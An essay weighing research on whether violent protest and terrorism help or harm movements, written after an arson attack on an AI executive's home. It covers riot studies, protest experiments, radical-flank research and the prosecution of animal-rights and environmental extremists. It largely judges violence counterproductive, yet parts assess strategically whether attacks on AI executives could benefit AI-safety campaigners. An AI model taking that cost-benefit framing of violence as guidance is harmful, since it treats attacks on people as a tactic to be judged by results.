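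In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), the political scientist Fortna argued that most earlier studies lacked a suitable comparison. She compared civil-war rebel groups that used terrorism with those that did not. The groups that did not use terrorism won about 20% of the time, according to Slate (2015). Fortna acknowledged some arguable terrorist successes, but they were outside her data. Rebels who used terrorism were far less likely to reach a negotiated settlement, and when they did, they often won fewer concessions.

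This is better evidence than Abrahms's that terrorism itself hurts a group's chances, because the rebels who used it and those who didn't were all fighting civil wars. But rebels don't choose their tactics at random, and a group may turn to terrorism because it is already losing. Her more successful rebels were also violent, so her results suggest that terrorism is worse than other ways of fighting a war. They are only indirect evidence on whether firebombing works worse than lobbying a senator.

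Slate also lists cases in which violence seems to have worked. France withdrew from Algeria. The ANC, which bombed civilian targets in the 1980s, achieved essentially everything it wanted when apartheid ended. The Irish Republican Army won concessions from Britain in the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. In all three conflicts the fighters spoke for a large population with its own grievance, and the ANC had mass support and also used peaceful methods, so it is hard to say what the bombs contributed.

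Scholars have changed their minds more than once about whether terrorism works. According to Abrahms (2012), political scientists around the turn of the century tended to think that it often won major concessions, but later studies reached the opposite conclusion. Robert Pape, the best-known proponent of the view that terrorism works, counted 11 campaigns of suicide terrorism between 1980 and 2003 and found that six preceded significant policy changes. Abrahms objected that ten of the 11 targeted just three countries and that Pape counted small concessions as victories. For example, Pape treated Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167% in the same period. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a concession must be to count as a success.

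### Riots and the 1968 election

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied a question closer to the backfire claim, which was how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected news coverage, Congress, public opinion and votes. His study also fills part of the gap in Stephan and Chenoweth's list, because the civil rights movement sought changes to the law rather than a new regime.

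He first compared how counties voted in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants or arrests took place within 100 miles in the two years before the election. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by roughly 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In counties that were at least 90% white, violent protests lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. The violence therefore seems to have helped the Republicans, who were less closely aligned with civil rights.

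Riots do not break out at random. Rising racial tension in a place might lead to both a riot and a swing to the Republicans, even if the riot itself changed nobody's vote. Wasow compared counties that were alike in population, urbanisation and several other respects, but this could not account for differences that nobody recorded, so he also used data on the weather.

After an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests followed, about 95% of them within a week. News of his death reached the whole country, but it rained only in some places that week. People are less likely to gather in the street when it rains, so the weather made it partly a matter of chance which places had riots. Rain in April also has no obvious direct effect on how a county votes in November.

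Wasow first used rainfall within 50 miles of each county's centre to predict whether the county would be close to a violent protest. He then tested whether the predicted protests, rather than the actual ones, were associated with a fall in the Democratic vote share. Because the predictions come from rainfall and from facts about the county that he had already allowed for, they should not reflect any hidden local tension. In counties at least 90% white, he estimated that violent protests reduced the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points.

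He also tested periods when rainfall should have had no effect. Rainfall in the first days of April, before the assassination, had no significant relationship with the November vote, and neither did rainfall from 11 to 30 April, when few protests took place. If wet counties had been turning away from the Republicans for some other reason, rain in those periods should probably have predicted the vote too.

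The result is still less precise than it looks. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so a thousand neighbouring counties provide much less information than a thousand separate experiments. If the regions that happened to be dry that week were also turning against the Democrats for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute that shift to the riots. The rainfall estimate is also at least three times as large as the 1.6 to 1.8 points that Wasow got for the same riots by comparing counties directly. The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size because it is the same in both estimates.

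Even a small effect could have mattered, because the election was close. Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the April riots, giving the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, about two extra points in each county that had been near a riot. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. This assumes that the riots moved votes from Humphrey to Richard Nixon, who campaigned on law and order, and not to the third candidate, George Wallace.

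Wasow traced the effect through the newspapers and Congress. Headlines about riots rose and fell with the riots. Nonviolent protests led to more headlines about civil rights, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. In most years, members of Congress talked more about riots soon after violence broke out, and they added an anti-riot measure to the Civil Rights Act of 1968. The share of Americans who named crime and disorder as the country's most important problem reached about 41% in August 1967.

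That resembles the first steps of the credibility argument, in which reporters cover the violence and politicians respond to the coverage. Like some AI-safety campaigners, Wasow also separates strategy from morality. Science News' *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism* quotes him as writing that answering violent repression in kind "may be moral" but may not be strategic.

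### Riots that won concessions

Other researchers have found that riots sometimes helped. According to Wasow's summary, a 2019 article by Enos, Kaufman and Sands found that the violence of the 1992 Los Angeles riot mobilised some voters and caused a liberal shift in favour of certain ballot initiatives on education.

The two results are compatible. Wasow measured presidential voting in mostly white counties, many of them far from any riot. Enos and his colleagues looked at votes on local policies in the place where the riot happened, where some people may have known the rioters' grievances at first hand. Violence could win sympathy nearby but lose it across the country. If that explains the difference, it isn't encouraging for anyone who wants a national law or an international treaty, because most of the people they have to persuade would live far from the violence.

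Wasow's review of earlier research includes more evidence of this kind. William Gamson found in 1975 that "unruly" groups that used violence did better than nonviolent ones, though he thought this might apply only when the public was inclined to excuse the violence. His cases ended in 1945, before most Americans could see riots on television. Richard Fording found that, under specific conditions, political violence by Black Americans led to more welfare spending. John Skrentny found that the sense of crisis after riots helped persuade white business and political leaders to support affirmative action.

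Several other studies associate the same kind of unrest with higher spending on the police. A government can expand a welfare programme to calm people down and also hire police officers in case the unrest continues. AI-safety campaigners could get more security measures without any concessions, since a government that wanted to prevent another attack on an executive would find it much easier to pay for guards than to stop AI development.

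### One attacker and a policy movement

None of these scholars' datasets would include an attack like the one on Altman's home in April. One man with no organisation behind him is not a campaign by Stephan and Chenoweth's definition, a terrorist organisation on the State Department's list or a rebel group in a civil war. Wasow counted only protests with at least ten participants or arrests.

One campaigner who reviewed the research on protests argued that the firebombing was much more like a protest than an uprising. That is true of its scale and its setting, a rich democracy where nobody was trying to overthrow the government. But politicians can see from a rioting crowd that many people are angry, whereas they can more easily decide that a single attacker was ill. This weakens the case for expecting concessions. It also weakens the case for expecting a large backlash, since voters who think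 an attacker was deranged may not blame anybody else.

Scale is another reason not to borrow Wasow's numbers. Enos urged caution about applying them even to recent riots, telling the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics has changed a great deal since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than anything more recent. The burning of a gate in San Francisco did much less damage than even the recent riots. It made national news because of who lived there, so an attack may not need a crowd to change what reporters write about for a few days. But Americans became preoccupied with law and order over several years of repeated riots.

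The movement's aims also make a difference. Another campaigner, who condemned the attack and cited Chenoweth's research, admitted that it is unclear how to apply studies of independence and regime change to a movement with narrower policy goals, but expected nonviolence to matter even more for such a movement. There is good reason to agree, because a rebel army can take over a government without persuading its opponents, while campaigners who want a treaty between the United States and China have to persuade officials who are free to refuse.

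However, the advantages that Stephan and Chenoweth attribute to nonviolence may be smaller for a policy movement. Peaceful revolutions can succeed because a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey him. AI companies depend on their engineers, but PauseAI would need mass resignations to have the same effect, and Yudkowsky expects companies to replace the people they lose. Nonviolence could be the better choice for the AI-safety movement and still have much less than a 53% chance of success.

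The closest parallel to the movement's position inside AI companies comes from universities. Fabio Rojas, whose work Wasow also cites, found that the success of Black-led campus protests depended on how disruptive they were, and that more disruptive protests made it harder for sympathetic administrators to support the protesters' demands. An attack could put AI-safety campaigners' sympathisers in AI companies and legislatures in a similar position. But Rojas studied disruption by students, so this is only an analogy.

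### Publication bias and violent movements that won

After the April attack, one commenter in an online discussion of the research objected that nobody wants to write a paper concluding that violent protest works, and no reviewer wants to approve one. If so, the published studies would make violence look less effective than it is.

The history of the field doesn't fit this objection well. Pape published prominently on the success of suicide terrorism, and Gamson, Fording, Skrentny, and Enos and his colleagues all published evidence that violence or riots brought some gains. Abrahms in 2006 and Stephan and Chenoweth in 2008 presented themselves as challenging a consensus that violence was effective. A young scholar then might have had more to gain from a surprising result in favour of nonviolence. Academic fashion may have changed since, and Chenoweth and Stephan's book won major prizes, so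 the objection could be more serious for recent work. The objection is a reason to trust the direction of these findings more than their exact size.

The same sceptic argued that successful violent organisations frighten people out of calling them violent, or redirect the public's anger at their opponents. This is a stronger objection to surveys about whether people like a violent group than to research on outcomes. Abrahms compared what groups demanded with what they got, and fear of calling a group violent doesn't change whether it achieved a demand such as a Palestinian state. Another participant made much the same point about Hamas. Abrahms recorded limited success for Hamas in establishing a state and none in destroying Israel. But labels affect which groups get into a study, and the State Department might never list a movement as a terrorist organisation if it had already won and formed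 a government.

Several people offered counterexamples. The American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks took up arms and gained power. Former members of the Weather Underground, which carried out bombings in the United States, later got respectable university jobs, though that had not been their goal. Someone replied that the American revolutionaries had declared a new government and then defended it, which is different from using violence to force an existing government to adopt a policy.

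The more general reply is that functioning police make violence less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky made a similar qualification when he said that his claim about the success of nonviolent movements holds especially in states with functioning police. On this view, the American Revolution and Russia in 1917 are poor guides to modern California, where the authorities can usually find an attacker before anyone else joins in. A defender of the argument added that violent uprisings now win mainly through civil wars, and that almost all recent civil wars began when a government shot at peaceful protesters.

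This is plausible, and the arrest of a suspect within hours of the April attack is a small example. But neither Yudkowsky nor his defender gave any figures, and when a reader asked for the statistics, no one in the discussion cited a study that compared countries by the quality of their police. Stephan and Chenoweth adjusted for how democratic each government was, but that doesn't measure police quality, since many dictatorships have very effective police.

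## Experiments on how violence changes public support

Wasow needed rainfall to separate the effect of the 1968 riots from the tensions behind them, but experimenters avoid that problem by inventing the protest. They write several versions of a news story that differ in what the protesters did, give each participant one version at random, and ask how much the participant supports the group and its cause. Because the versions are assigned at random, if people who read about violence give lower ratings on average, the story is probably the reason.

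These experiments come close to directly testing the credibility argument if participants rate the cause or peaceful groups that share it, as well as the violent group. Violence backfires through public opinion only if support falls for the cause or for those peaceful groups.

### A street fight with white nationalists

In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran a typical experiment of this kind. They recruited 800 people online and gave each of them a story in which white nationalists protested against the removal of Confederate monuments, and anti-racists turned up to oppose them. The stories drew on real protests in Charlottesville, Virginia, and Berkeley, California, in August 2017, but the researchers invented some details.

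In the four versions, the violence came from neither side, only the anti-racists, only the white nationalists, or both sides. Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018) gives some of the wording, in which counter-protesters with homemade shields knocked a white nationalist to the ground, one punched and kicked a man lying there, and others used pepper spray.

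When only the anti-racists were violent, participants found them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. Participants also became more supportive of the white nationalists. The white nationalists lost no support through their own violence, because participants already thought them extremely unreasonable. Their violence also did not increase support for the anti-racists overall.

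The result for the anti-racists is more relevant here, because AI-safety campaigners presumably have more of a reputation to lose than white nationalists do. The extra support for the victims is also evidence against the idea that an attack would turn people against AI companies. If readers became more sympathetic even to white nationalists who had been in a fight, they could easily become more sympathetic to an executive whose house somebody had tried to burn. That fits nablatheta's prediction that victims become martyrs, though the experiment measured small shifts in sympathy after one article.

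### The size of the difference

*Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies with 4,598 participants. People not involved in the dispute supported nonviolent movements more than violent ones, with an effect size of d = 0.25.

The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. If people rate a movement from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 28 points, a d of 0.25 is a gap of 7 points. The two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about peaceful protest would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the story made no difference.

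That figure compares nonviolence with violence, so it can't show whether violence reduced support or nonviolence increased it. Some of the studies also had a control or baseline group, which helps to separate the two effects. Compared with the baseline, nonviolence made people slightly more willing to help the movement (d = 0.17), and violence made almost no difference (d = −0.03), lowering willingness by less than one point on the same 100-point scale.

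The campaigner who compared the April firebombing to a protest cited the meta-analysis but presented the 0.25 as the benefit of nonviolence alone. The campaigner also gave −0.04 for violence, trivially different from −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, so the interval gives a rough idea of which values are compatible with the data. If the campaigner's interval is correct, those values range from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3, so the data don't show whether violence does harm.

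This supports the backfire claim much less than it seems to. The meta-analysis suggests that people respond better to a march than to an attack, which is a good reason to choose the march. But the backfire claim is that an attack leaves the movement worse off than if nobody had acted, and on that comparison the average loss is close to zero. Even the peaceful version in Simpson and his colleagues' 2018 experiment described a protest, so the experiment doesn't show whether the anti-racists lost goodwill by fighting or only missed out on goodwill that a peaceful counter-protest would have earned.

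The benefit of nonviolence is uncertain too. Its p-value was 0.09, which means that if nonviolence had no effect, researchers would see a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%. Orazani and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true gap between nonviolence and violence is probably smaller than 0.25. This gives the sceptic's complaint that nobody publishes papers in favour of violent protest more support here than it had for research on terrorism, where it was weak.

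However, the near-zero average would understate a respected group's loss of support if several of the 16 studies used unpopular groups, because a widely hated group has little support left to lose, as with the white nationalists.

### From the protesters to their cause

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested whether extreme protests reduce support for the cause as well as for the protesters. They ran six experiments with 3,399 participants in total, according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia. The scenarios included protests at a Donald Trump campaign event, against police violence, about abortion, for and against gun control, and in defence of animals (Science Codex, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds*). Some participants read about moderate protests and others about extreme ones, which seemed harmful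 to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking highways or vandalising property.

Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five of them it also reduced support for the movement's central cause, and people's ideology and previous views made little difference. This is better evidence for the credibility argument than anything in the meta-analysis, because it suggests that people who dislike what protesters did may become less supportive of the protesters' cause. The main comparison is still between extreme and moderate protest, so part of the gap might come from moderate protests winning people over.

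The last three experiments also examined why support fell. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less and so supported it less. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* found a similar moral reaction in an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Participants strongly preferred nonviolent movements, mainly because they valued nonviolence in itself rather than because they expected it to work. Campaigners who condemn an attack only because it would be ineffective may therefore not address most people's main objection to it.

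Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff surveyed 121 activists in a pilot study described in Stanford GSB's *Activist's Dilemma*. All but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take part in extreme protest, and they believed that it would increase popular support. The AI-safety campaigners who warn against violence expect the opposite, and the experiments support them on this point.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, raises a good objection to all such experiments. They show moderate and extreme protests to the same number of people, but in real life the extreme ones get far more coverage. A movement might therefore gain more in total from a disruptive protest that millions of people hear about than from a march that few people hear about, even if the march makes a better impression on each person who hears about it.

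But wider coverage helps only if the average person who hears about the protest becomes at least a little more favourable. If people become less favourable on average, more coverage does more damage. If the average effect is near zero, as it was for violence in the meta-analysis, reaching millions of readers achieves little. Ozden's objection is therefore a better defence of disruptive protest than of attacks on people.

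Just Stop Oil was a British climate group that disrupted traffic, sporting events and museums from 2022 to 2025. It threw soup at a Van Gogh painting but described its campaign as nonviolent. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) analysed three years of newspaper coverage and ran opinion surveys. In April 2023, Just Stop Oil's actions got more coverage than an Extinction Rebellion march at least a hundred times the size of the largest Just Stop Oil protest.

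Much of the coverage had little to do with oil. The most common category for articles that mentioned the group was "civil unrest", followed by crime and legal action, and tennis had almost as many articles as climate change. In the *Daily Mail*, which mentioned the group more than any other newspaper, 32% of the articles over two years used the word "eco-zealots". Coverage also rose when courts sentenced members of the group. If reporters covered a few people who interrupted tennis matches this way, they would probably cover an attempted murder trial similarly, so advocates of the credibility argument are right to expect stories that leave out the arguments about AI.

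Berglund and colleagues found no evidence that Just Stop Oil, despite its bad publicity, turned the public or policymakers against the government's net-zero policies, and the group got politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. Its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear. But most British people already knew about climate change, so one group's behaviour may have had little influence on their views. People who have only recently heard of superintelligence could be easier to put off.

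Other research on disruptive climate protest is also mixed. According to *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, some studies found lower support for activists or their policies, while others found no harm or even greater concern about the climate.

### The radical flank effect

Violence might help the moderates even if it makes the violent group unpopular. People could compare a peaceful group with a violent one and decide that the peaceful group is reasonable. This is the positive radical flank effect, which psychologists would call a contrast effect. Or people could lump the two groups together and think worse of both. This is the negative radical flank effect, which is much the same as guilt by association. Moros was relying on contrast when he predicted that the public would distinguish a violent faction from the mainstream, while campaigners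 who fear the word "ecoterrorist" expect guilt by association.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities. Each participant first read about a group with either moderate or radical demands and either moderate or radical tactics. All participants then read the same description of a second, peaceful group and rated it.

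The first experiment, with about 1,100 people, was about animal rights. When its tactics were moderate, the first group held marches and teach-ins. When they were radical, it blocked traffic, stopped people from entering meat companies' offices and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and some of its activists advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, with about 1,650 people, was about the climate movement. The radical activists damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The peaceful group lobbied governments, organised petitions and held demonstrations.

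In both experiments, radical tactics by the first group made the peaceful group more popular. In the climate experiment, support for the peaceful group averaged 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it didn't. The difference of 3.8 points is about 0.14 standard deviations, and the animal rights result was about the same size. The 95% interval for the climate result runs from about 1 point to 6.5, so the effect was probably real but could have been tiny. Participants also said they were slightly more willing to attend the peaceful group's events or sign its petitions.

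The radical groups themselves lost a lot of support. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the peaceful group gained. That loss matters less when the attacker acts alone and has no organisation to lose members or donations. Reading about the radical group did not reduce participants' support for the wider causes, measured by their willingness to eat less meat and their support for climate policies. This conflicts with *The activist's dilemma*, in which extreme protest usually reduced support for the cause. One possible reason is that everyone in the 2022 experiments also read about a peaceful group and may have had it in mind when answering.

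This is the best experimental evidence against the backfire claim, but it has several weaknesses. The most important is that Simpson and colleagues had every participant read about two groups, never about the peaceful group alone. The results show that a peaceful group looks better beside a radical group than beside another peaceful one. They can't show whether a movement is better off with a violent wing than without one, which is what we'd need to know about an attack.

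The timing also favoured a contrast effect, as the researchers acknowledge, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who reads about a firebombing in April and first hears of PauseAI in June might remember only that people who worry about AI are dangerous. The researchers also told participants plainly that there were two organisations. In real life, opponents can blur the difference, and a polarised press can help them. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, for example, blames talk of existential risk for radicalising Moreno-Gama, which connects him to everyone who talks that way. But moderates can also distance themselves from the violence, which might strengthen the contrast. They did not do so in the experiments.

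Radical tactics may also help the peaceful group more when the radical group's demands are moderate. In the animal rights experiment, support for the peaceful group rose by 0.42 points on the rating scale when the radical group wanted better conditions on farms, but by only 0.05 when it wanted people to stop using animals altogether. The climate experiment had a smaller difference in the same direction. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But many people would consider stopping superintelligence a radical demand, so campaigners shouldn't count on the larger gain if someone attacks an AI executive for that cause.

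### What happened after a real riot

Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied the radical flank effect outside the laboratory in a 2019 article. In May 2016, a riot broke out in Barcelona while interviewers were conducting a survey. A squatters' group with links to Spain's anti-austerity movement led the riot, but the movement was otherwise nonviolent. The researchers compared people who happened to answer before the riot with people who answered after it.

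Support for the movement fell, much more among opponents, weak supporters and people with no strong position than among core supporters. This is guilt by association, and it happened to an established movement after a real event that people heard about outside the study. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 experiments, because Muñoz and Anduiza asked about the movement as a whole, while Simpson and colleagues asked about one named peaceful group. People might think less of "the movement" and still approve of an organisation that they know is separate.

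That offers PauseAI little reassurance, because too few voters have heard of it and most voters are more like the uncommitted people in Barcelona than the core supporters.

Berglund and colleagues write that experiments support the positive effect, but that surveys around real events do so only "to a very small extent". The Barcelona result seems the better guide to the effect of an attack in the name of AI safety, though one riot in one city is limited evidence.

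### Tactics nobody tested

None of the protesters in these experiments tried to kill anyone. The worst violence participants read about was the beating in the white nationalist story; the other stories involved stones, blood, vandalism and blocked roads. Just Stop Oil's protests were milder still, and the Barcelona rioters fought in the street rather than attacking somebody at home. An experiment on traffic disruption therefore can't show that attempted murder would help the moderates, or how much harm it would do.

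Attempted murder would presumably reduce support more, since participants reacted to how immoral the protest seemed. A person who punches an opponent in a brawl also has excuses that someone who plans an arson attack does not. But support wouldn't necessarily fall in proportion. The stories described activists acting together, so participants had good reason to hold the group responsible. They would have less reason to do so after an attack by one person.

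The contrast might also be stronger, because almost any peaceful campaigner looks reasonable compared with a would-be murderer. Or the crime might be so shocking that people stop distinguishing between peaceful and violent campaigners. The experiments don't show which of these is right.

These experiments also used causes that participants already knew, such as abortion, gun control and the climate. Reactions were fairly similar across these causes and across political parties, which is a reason to expect similar reactions for AI. But people who have never thought about superintelligence might judge the whole idea by news of an attack. A proper test would give some people a report of an attack on an AI executive and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups about AI laws and a named campaign group. The unrelated story would provide a baseline, which many of these studies lack because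 they compare one protest with another.

### Officials, funders and police

Participants give their answers soon after reading about a group, which is usually fictional. *Do Protests Work?*, a review by a donor to PauseAI US, leaves out laboratory experiments because what people say in them may not match what they do. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* adds that context can change the reaction. For instance, the public may side with the protesters if the authorities respond with violence of their own.

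A more serious limitation for the backfire claim is that ordinary participants can't cancel a grant, open an investigation or refuse a meeting. A charity that funds AI-safety research might agree with PauseAI and still stop funding campaigners after an attack, because its trustees don't want to explain the connection to a journalist. For a small organisation, losing one such donor could outweigh a four-point rise in popularity. Police also answer to their superiors and the law, so they may investigate a group that the public likes.

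Commons Library's *Protest Movements* refers to experiments on support among elected representatives as well as the public. But a politician who tells a researcher that she supports a peaceful group may still be unwilling to be photographed with it. Her security staff may now regard its members as a risk, and she may worry about her own safety.

Governments can react harshly even when public opinion on the cause hardly changes. According to Berglund and colleagues, several countries have passed stricter protest laws in response to climate activism. In July 2024, a British court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison, although the group's protests had not turned the public against climate policy.

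## How attacks changed the treatment of environmental and animal-rights activists

American and British officials have dealt before with large peaceful movements that had a small violent fringe. In the 1990s and early 2000s, activists using the names Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and Animal Liberation Front (ALF) set fires, damaged laboratories and released animals across the United States. Neither front had a formal membership, and much larger organisations campaigned lawfully for some of the same goals. A separate campaign in Britain and the United States tried to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences.

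These cases are the closest precedent for an attack by someone on the fringe of the AI-safety movement, but there were far more of them. The FBI counted more than 1,200 crimes that animal-rights and environmental extremists claimed responsibility for between January 1990 and June 2004. Critics of the AI-safety movement can point to one fire, at Sam Altman's home.

### The spread of "ecoterrorism"

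The word "eco-terrorism" was in use before most of the arson attacks. Ron Arnold, a campaigner against environmental regulation, used it as the title of a 1983 article in *Reason* magazine. Congress also put "terrorism" in the name of a federal offence in 1992, 14 years before it passed the better-known Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2011) show that the section on crimes against animal businesses originally had the heading "Animal enterprise terrorism".

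By February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, federal officials were routinely using the word "eco-terrorism". That month, a House subcommittee held a hearing on "eco-terrorism and lawlessness on the national forests". McInnis called the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) and the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) environmental terrorist groups in *Opening Statement for the Honorable Scott McInnis* (2002). The FBI's domestic terrorism chief testified the same day, in *The Threat of Eco-Terrorism* (Jarboe, 2002).

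Jarboe told Congress that the ALF was a terrorist group but acknowledged that its philosophy discouraged harm to people and animals. The encyclopedia entry *Eco-terrorism* reports that civil-rights activists saw a political double standard in officials' eagerness to call property crime terrorism when environmentalists committed it. The officials were using something like the broader definition of violence, which includes damage to empty buildings.

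### The FBI's ranking of the threat

In May 2005 James Inhofe, the Republican chairman of a Senate committee, announced that the ELF and ALF were the country's "No. 1 domestic terror concern", ahead of white supremacists, militias and anti-abortion groups. *Eco-terrorism Specifically Examining the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front* (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, 2007), the hearing transcript, shows that the FBI's witness, John Lewis, agreed when senators questioned him. In his written evidence, *Statement of John E. Lewis* (2005), he was a little more cautious, describing the movements as "one of" the most serious domestic threats, and he reported over 150 open investigations.

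Lewis said the ranking reflected the number of crimes, their cost and how widely they had spread across the country. A ranking by deaths would have been very different. Senator Frank Lautenberg pointed out that there had been at least five fatal attacks on abortion doctors since 1993, while environmental attacks had killed nobody.

Lewis's numbers also need some care. His total included crimes that the groups had merely claimed on their websites. He said nearly 70% of the incidents were "acts of violence", but he put arson and other crimes at only about 10%, so most of the violence was probably vandalism. He also told the committee that attacks were becoming more frequent, but Senator Jim Jeffords cited testimony the FBI's own director had given three months earlier that serious incidents had fallen in 2004.

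Lewis reasonably replied that the arsonists had been lucky that nobody had died. A 2003 fire in San Diego destroyed an unfinished apartment complex, did an estimated $22 million of damage and forced over 400 people out of their homes. AI-safety campaigners can't assume that officials will treat an attack as minor just because nobody was hurt.

### Operation Backfire and longer sentences

In 2004 the FBI merged several unsolved arson investigations in the Pacific Northwest into one, Operation Backfire. In January 2006 prosecutors announced an indictment of 11 people for fires and sabotage in five western states between 1996 and 2001. Ten defendants pleaded guilty, and in 2007 Ann Aiken, a federal judge in Oregon, sentenced them to between about three and 13 years in prison.

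Prosecutors asked her to apply the terrorism enhancement in the federal sentencing guidelines. It covers crimes that involved, or were meant to promote, a "federal crime of terrorism". Such a crime must be on the statute's list of offences, which includes arson, and must be intended to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it.

The guidelines give each crime an offence level and each offender a criminal history category from I to VI. The enhancement raises the offence level by 12, to a minimum of 32, and puts even a first-time offender in category VI. At level 32, the recommended sentence is about 10 to 12½ years in category I and about 17½ to 22 years in category VI. Judges may impose shorter sentences, and Aiken did. She considered each defendant's motive separately and applied the enhancement to only some of them, since burning a private company's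 property does not by itself show an intention to coerce the government.

The US Attorney in San Francisco has set a similar condition for treating the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism. An attacker who wrote that he wanted to force a change in the law could therefore face a much longer sentence than one who only hated the victim. But Operation Backfire is poor evidence for the repression chain, because the people who went to prison had admitted taking part in the crimes.

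### The Huntingdon prosecutions

Huntingdon tested medicines, farm chemicals and other products on animals in Britain and New Jersey. After a television programme showed undercover footage of animal abuse at one of its British laboratories, activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to shut the company down. According to *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer* (2009), a decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the campaign combined lawful demonstrations with vandalism, threats and harassment, and spread to at least ten firms that did business with Huntingdon. In February 2001 three masked people beat the company's managing director outside his home in England.

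The campaign led several firms to stop dealing with Huntingdon, but the laboratories stayed open, and the British government arranged for the Bank of England to provide the company with banking services.

American prosecutors charged SHAC's US branch and seven activists in May 2004. The Southern Poverty Law Center saw at once that the case would test whether people could go to prison for website posts that encouraged others to harass someone. In March 2006 a jury convicted the organisation and the six activists who stood trial. The charges included conspiracy to violate the 1992 Animal Enterprise Protection Act. In September the judge sentenced the six to between 12 and 72 months in prison.

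On appeal, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected their website and speeches. The Third Circuit applied two tests from Supreme Court cases of 1969:

- *Brandenburg v. Ohio* allows the government to punish somebody for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.
- *Watts v. United States* allows it to punish a "true threat" but not political exaggeration. Judges consider the context, whether the threat was conditional and how the listeners reacted.

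Under these tests, much of what SHAC published was lawful. The court protected reports of past crimes, speeches in praise of violence and announcements of demonstrations outside people's homes, as long as the demonstrators obeyed court orders. It did not protect posts that organised supporters to overload companies' computers at a set time, or efforts to frighten new targets by reminding them what had happened to earlier ones.

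Josh Harper's conviction shows why a peaceful activist might worry. The judges wrote that his personal conduct did not "cross the line of illegality" and that punishing him for his speeches alone would be unconstitutional. But they allowed the jury to treat the speeches, along with his other contacts, as circumstantial evidence that he had joined a conspiracy, and he was sentenced to three years. FindLaw's *A First Amendment Challenge to Animal Activists' Convictions* criticized the case, describing Harper as someone who had simply advocated and praised what others did.

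Judges also disagreed about which of the activists' actions were crimes. A Massachusetts court had dismissed charges that Lauren Gazzola, the group's campaign coordinator, had threatened to burn down a man's house, because it thought the First Amendment protected her words in that setting. The Third Circuit called the same words a true threat. One of the three judges on the panel, D. Michael Fisher, would have reversed all the convictions under the 1992 animal enterprise law. He thought the law did not cover attacks on firms that dealt with Huntingdon, and most of the evidence was about those firms. He accepted that the evidence was sufficient for the harassment and stalking charges.

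### New offences in Britain and the United States

Parliament acted first, creating two offences in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 to protect animal research organisations. Each carries a maximum sentence of five years. Section 145 makes it a crime to harm such an organisation by committing or threatening certain unlawful acts that are meant or likely to make a supplier, customer or other business partner break off a contract. These acts include crimes and some civil wrongs, for which people can normally only be sued. Section 146 makes it a crime to threaten people because of their connection with animal research in order to stop them from doing something lawful. Asking a firm to drop a contract is still legal if it involves no unlawful act or threat.

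In the United States, the FBI asked for a broader law. Lewis told the Senate in May 2005 that the existing statute did not cover many of the extremists' crimes. In October, Inhofe held a second hearing, on SHAC, and said in *Opening Statement by Chairman Inhofe* (2005) that the group relied on "crimes of violence and a campaign of fear". Congress passed a broader bill in autumn 2006, and it became law on 27 November.

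The U.S. Congress' *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006) applies to anyone who uses interstate travel or communications for the purpose of damaging or interfering with an animal enterprise. That term covers farms, laboratories, zoos, pet shops and many other businesses. The offender must also do one of the following, or attempt or conspire to do it:

- intentionally damage property, or cause its loss, where the property belongs to the enterprise or to anyone connected with it; or
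- intentionally make someone reasonably fear death or serious injury, for themselves or their close family, through at least two acts such as threats, vandalism, trespass or harassment.

The maximum sentence is one year if the economic damage is no more than $10,000 and nobody has reason to fear serious injury, 20 years if the damage exceeds $1 million, and life if somebody dies. Economic damage includes lost profits, but not losses from a lawful boycott. Congress wrote that the Act does not prohibit peaceful picketing or any other expression that the First Amendment protects.

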